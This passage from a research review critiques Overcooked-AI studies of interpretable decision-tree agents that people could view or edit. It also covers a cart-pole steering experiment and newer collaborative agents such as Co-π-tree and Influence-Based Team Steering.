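and a correction for small samples raises this to about 1.3. Suppose scores in Forced Coordination varied between people by 60 points, the value of one delivered soup. Seeing the tree would then have had to add nearly 80 points to be reliably detectable. A benefit of half a standard deviation, or 30 points, would show up in fewer than one in five such experiments, and finding it reliably would take about 64 people per group. The study also made many comparisons and corrected for them, which raises the bar further. The same arithmetic casts doubt on the size of the editing effect, because an effect that reaches significance with so few people is likely to be an overestimate.

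Still, nothing in the results suggests that a larger study would have found a big benefit. In Forced Coordination, the hidden-tree group ranked closer to the network than the view-only group did. In the final round of Optional Collaboration, the editing group's scores were significantly higher than the view-only group's but not the hidden-tree group's, which probably means that the view-only group scored slightly lower than the hidden-tree group. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if reading the tree helped.

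The trees were also very small. After pruning, the tree for Forced Coordination had two leaves and the one for Optional Collaboration had three. A two-leaf tree tests only one of the 13 facts the agent could be responding to. A reader sees at once which fact it is, while someone watching the agent has to work it out. But everyone played the first round before seeing a tree, and four rounds may be enough to notice most of what such a simple agent does, so the tree may have shown people things they already knew.

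A third possibility is that people learned something from the tree and couldn't use it, because the agent was weak. In simulation, the researchers measured each agent with the partner type it had trained with:

| Kitchen | Tree | Network | Tree as a share of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 315 | 403 | 78% |
| Optional Collaboration | 171 | 295 | 58% |

A three-onion soup in Forced Coordination is worth 77 points with bonuses, so the gap there is a little more than one soup per round. In Optional Collaboration, the tree earned little more than half of what two scripted chefs earned by working separately. A player who reads that the agent never shares ingredients can stop waiting for tomatoes but can't make it pass one.

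The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it never tested what people knew. It measured scores, workload, several kinds of opinion about the agent and the usability of the interface. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports a test in which people predicted the agent's action, and the experimenters never paused the game to ask participants what the agent was doing. The only related claim in the appendix is that the tree gives users some awareness of the agent's behaviour and lets them "possibly, simulate" its decisions. The experiment therefore assumed the first two claims in the chain, that people can run the policy correctly and that doing so makes them more aware. If those claims were false, the null result would not be evidence about whether awareness helps a team.

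Bowers and colleagues designed a surveillance experiment that would fill this gap. They predicted that people who had read about the agent or practised with it would score higher, answer more questions correctly about its behaviour in particular scenarios, and more often give orders to identify weapons, a choice that makes sense only to someone who knows the agent's strengths. The questions test whether people know the agent's rule, while the orders show whether they act on it. The Overcooked-AI study could have done the same by asking viewers between rounds what the agent would do in a given state, then checking whether they chose the job that complemented it.

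### Does editing teach people about the agent?

Editing might have raised scores because people came to understand the agent better, because they improved a poor agent, or because they adapted it to their own habits. For instance, a player who likes to fill pots could make the agent specialise in fetching dishes, which would help only that player.

The pattern across kitchens fits the second explanation best. Editing showed a benefit in Optional Collaboration, where the trained tree was furthest behind the network and had the most room to improve, but not in Forced Coordination, where the tree started out stronger. If the benefit had come mainly from understanding, the view-only group should have had some of it too, since they could study the tree whenever it was shown. This argument isn't decisive, because deciding what goes in each leaf probably teaches people more than only looking at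 the tree.

To predict the agent, a person who has written its rules must also know how often each branch of the tree comes into play and what the route-finding program does with the chosen action. A player who changes a leaf and sees the score go up may conclude that the change worked, even if the agent never reached that leaf and the score rose because the player had improved.

*Actionable AI* (Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of control and shows how far people can get without accurate understanding. In the experiment, 22 pairs of people had to steer a black-box agent that balances a pole on a moving cart. Nobody explained how the agent worked or what the controls did. One player, the influencer, could move and resize two circles on the screen. The other, the coach, could see the gates that the cart had to pass on alternate sides. Each pair had 30 minutes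 and could talk freely.

The circles changed the agent's choices without retraining it. At most steps, a program multiplied the agent's preference for each direction by a preference calculated from the circles, and the cart moved in the direction with the higher product. For example, if the agent's preferences are 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, and the preferences calculated from the circles are 0.3 for left and 0.7 for right, the products are 0.18 and 0.28, so the cart moves right even though the agent preferred left.

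Fourteen of the 22 pairs passed more than one gate in a row on average, a low threshold for what Boulard and colleagues consider a good level. Eight averaged more than three. The interviews and recordings suggest that 20 of the 22 influencers worked out how to use the circles to some purpose. They compared the circles to magnets, wind or gravity, and some of these comparisons were wrong. The researchers write that what mattered was "operating representations rather than correct representations", meaning beliefs good enough to act on.

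Several players decided that a big circle pushed the cart away, although the designers built the circles to attract it. Both descriptions are right, because a large circle pulls the cart sideways, the pole starts to fall the other way, and the agent then drives the cart back under the pole and away from the circle. The players' belief was useful because they could steer well with it, without knowing that an agent was correcting for their interference. Half the participants had been told beforehand that an AI controlled the cart, but 15 of those 22 said they had forgotten about it while playing.

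The circles overrode the agent in 4% to 18% of steps, with no relationship between how often they did so and how well the pair performed. The most successful pair averaged 11 gates in a row with overrides in under 5% of steps. They had found a setting that kept the cart safe and rarely interfered with the agent. Another pair passed 12 gates on their first attempt without touching the controls, but after they started experimenting with them, they almost never passed more than one.

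Unlike people who edit a tree, the influencers in the cart experiment never saw a policy. Boulard and colleagues also didn't ask people to predict the cart's next move, so their evidence about understanding comes from what players said. Still, the results suggest that a better score after editing isn't proof that people understand their agent, since they may only have learned which changes tend to help.

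Researchers could settle the question by giving edited trees to new players and letting only some of them see the tree. If both groups did as well as the person who edited it, editing would have improved only the agent. If the players who saw the tree did better than those who didn't, understanding would account for part of the gain. If the original editor did best, either they learned something by editing or they tailored the tree to themselves, and a prediction test could help distinguish the two.

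### Opinions, experience and the editing interface

The groups' opinions of the agent differed only in Optional Collaboration. There, editors found the teamwork more fluent than people with the adapting agent or the hidden tree did (p < 0.01 for both). They also saw more positive traits in the agent. Compared with the same two groups, people playing with the network also saw more positive traits in their agent, trusted it more and thought it contributed more.

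Paleja and colleagues observe that people generally preferred the agents that scored well, and Paleja's thesis reports the same tendency in the words participants used to describe their partner. But in Forced Coordination, opinions of the network and the trees didn't differ, even though the network scored far higher. People who could edit their agent didn't rate it significantly lower than others rated the network in either kitchen. Being able to change a partner may make people more forgiving of it, but with ten people per group, the study could also have missed a real difference.

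Viewing the tree didn't significantly change opinions in the 2024 study, but people in the Minecraft experiment felt closer to the agent when they could see its tree. The study designs may explain the difference. In the Minecraft experiment, each person rated the agent both with and without the tree, which cancels out differences in how generously people rate, while the 2024 study compared ratings from different people.

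In Optional Collaboration, people who knew decision trees well improved more over the rounds (p < 0.01) and scored higher in the final one, while gaming experience had no significant effect on final-round scores. The researchers take this to mean that readable agents may help engineers more than other people. However, the published test appears to combine all five groups, including the 20 people who never saw a tree. If familiarity with trees helped them too, it may just indicate a technical background or a methodical approach to the game. The paper doesn't report whether familiarity helped more in the groups that saw or edited a tree, which would support the researchers' interpretation.

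Users disagreed about how usable the interface was. Its average usability score was 58, with a standard deviation of 28, and some people scored it above 75 while others scored it below 35. Together with the split among editors in Forced Coordination, this suggests that an average is a poor guide to whether a given person will benefit from editing. To help people who struggle, Paleja and colleagues propose that the software check an edited tree for contradictions, or simulate a round before the person plays one. They also suggest letting people who find trees awkward describe the change they want in ordinary language.

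### Four rounds and Tuckman's stages

In 1965, the psychologist Bruce Tuckman described how small groups of people develop. Members get to know one another (*forming*), clash over how to work (*storming*), settle on shared ways of doing things (*norming*) and finally work well together (*performing*). Performance often drops early and then recovers.

Paleja and colleagues use these stages to interpret their results. Editors in Forced Coordination did worse after the first round and then began to recover, which the researchers describe as forming and storming followed by a move towards norming. Two groups improved in Optional Collaboration, which the researchers see as norming, when a team develops a strategy and a shared understanding of the task.

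The study didn't test this analogy. The overall change among editors in Forced Coordination was not significant, and with only four rounds, many different curves could be matched to some sequence of stages. A simpler explanation is that people's first edits broke a working policy and their later edits repaired it. Players of the cart game went through a similar dip when they began to move the circles.

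If the dip occurs because people and agents go through stages when they are new to each other, it should appear in every group, including those with a fixed agent. If it comes from bad edits, it should appear only among editors, and the researchers mention it only there. Running a record of each edited tree with a simulated partner would show which explanation is right, by testing whether the second-round versions were worse than the original.

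### Stronger partners since 2024

Paleja and colleagues recommend that researchers develop readable agents that start out as strong as black-box ones, and training methods that reward real collaboration over working side by side. They also recommend building interfaces that suit people of different abilities and studying teams over many more rounds.

There has been clear progress on the first guideline. Co-π-tree, the rule-based agent that Zhang and colleagues built with a language model in 2026, outscored a Fictitious Co-Play network in all ten combinations of kitchen and player position when both played with AI partners. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, it averaged 118 and 116 points in the two positions, against 43 and 38 for the network. In Forced Coordination, its weakest kitchen, it averaged 63 and 36, against 56 and 19. These scores aren't comparable with those from 2024, but they show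 that a readable agent no longer has to be the weaker partner. Researchers can now rerun the comparison between seeing and not seeing a tree with an agent that is worth understanding and whose tree has more than three leaves.

Black-box partners have improved too. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, address the second guideline with a method they call Influence-Based Team Steering. It has three stages:

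1. The program trains a varied pool of simulated teams. Besides the usual score, an agent earns a reward when its action makes it more likely that a teammate will soon do something useful, such as picking up an onion it has just put down.
2. A neural network learns to recognise which team in the pool the current play resembles.
3. The final agent trains with partners from the pool and earns a bonus whenever play starts to look more like that of the better teams.

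To calculate the bonus, the program first estimates the quality of recent play h as

Q(h) = Σₘ p(m) · S(m)

where p(m) is how strongly the play resembles team m and S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the pool has one team with a score of 0.9 and another with 0.3. If play resembles both equally, Q is 0.6. If a few steps later it resembles the better team with a weight of 0.8, Q has risen to 0.78 and the agent earns a bonus of 0.18, multiplied by a constant that sets how much steering counts. If Q falls, there is no penalty.

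Sheng and Paleja tested the steering agent with 30 people. Ten played alone with it, and the other 20 played in pairs, each forming a team of three with the agent. Everyone also played with agents trained by two other methods, MEP and GAMMA, which rely on a diverse population of practice partners. In Pipeline, a kitchen where ingredients have to pass through several hands before the team scores, people playing alone with the steering agent averaged 251 points, compared with 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA. In Forced Coordination, teams of three averaged 479 with the steering agent, compared with 435 with MEP and 423 with GAMMA. These four differences were the only significant ones among 12 comparisons.

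The study with people didn't include Fictitious Co-Play. With simulated partners controlled by a language model, the steering agent averaged 187 points and Fictitious Co-Play 111, with MEP and GAMMA in between. Fictitious Co-Play, the network that beat every tree group in 2024, is therefore well below the current standard for black-box partners, at least in simulation. In the three-player Pipeline kitchen, the learned agents still scored less than a simple strategy designed by people.

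Participants received no information about how any of the agents worked. People in the three-player teams trusted the machine less than they trusted each other. The steering agent also responds to how recent play has gone, which makes it harder to learn than a fixed policy. Each person or pair played only one round per kitchen with each agent, too few to show whether people would learn to predict the steering agent with practice.
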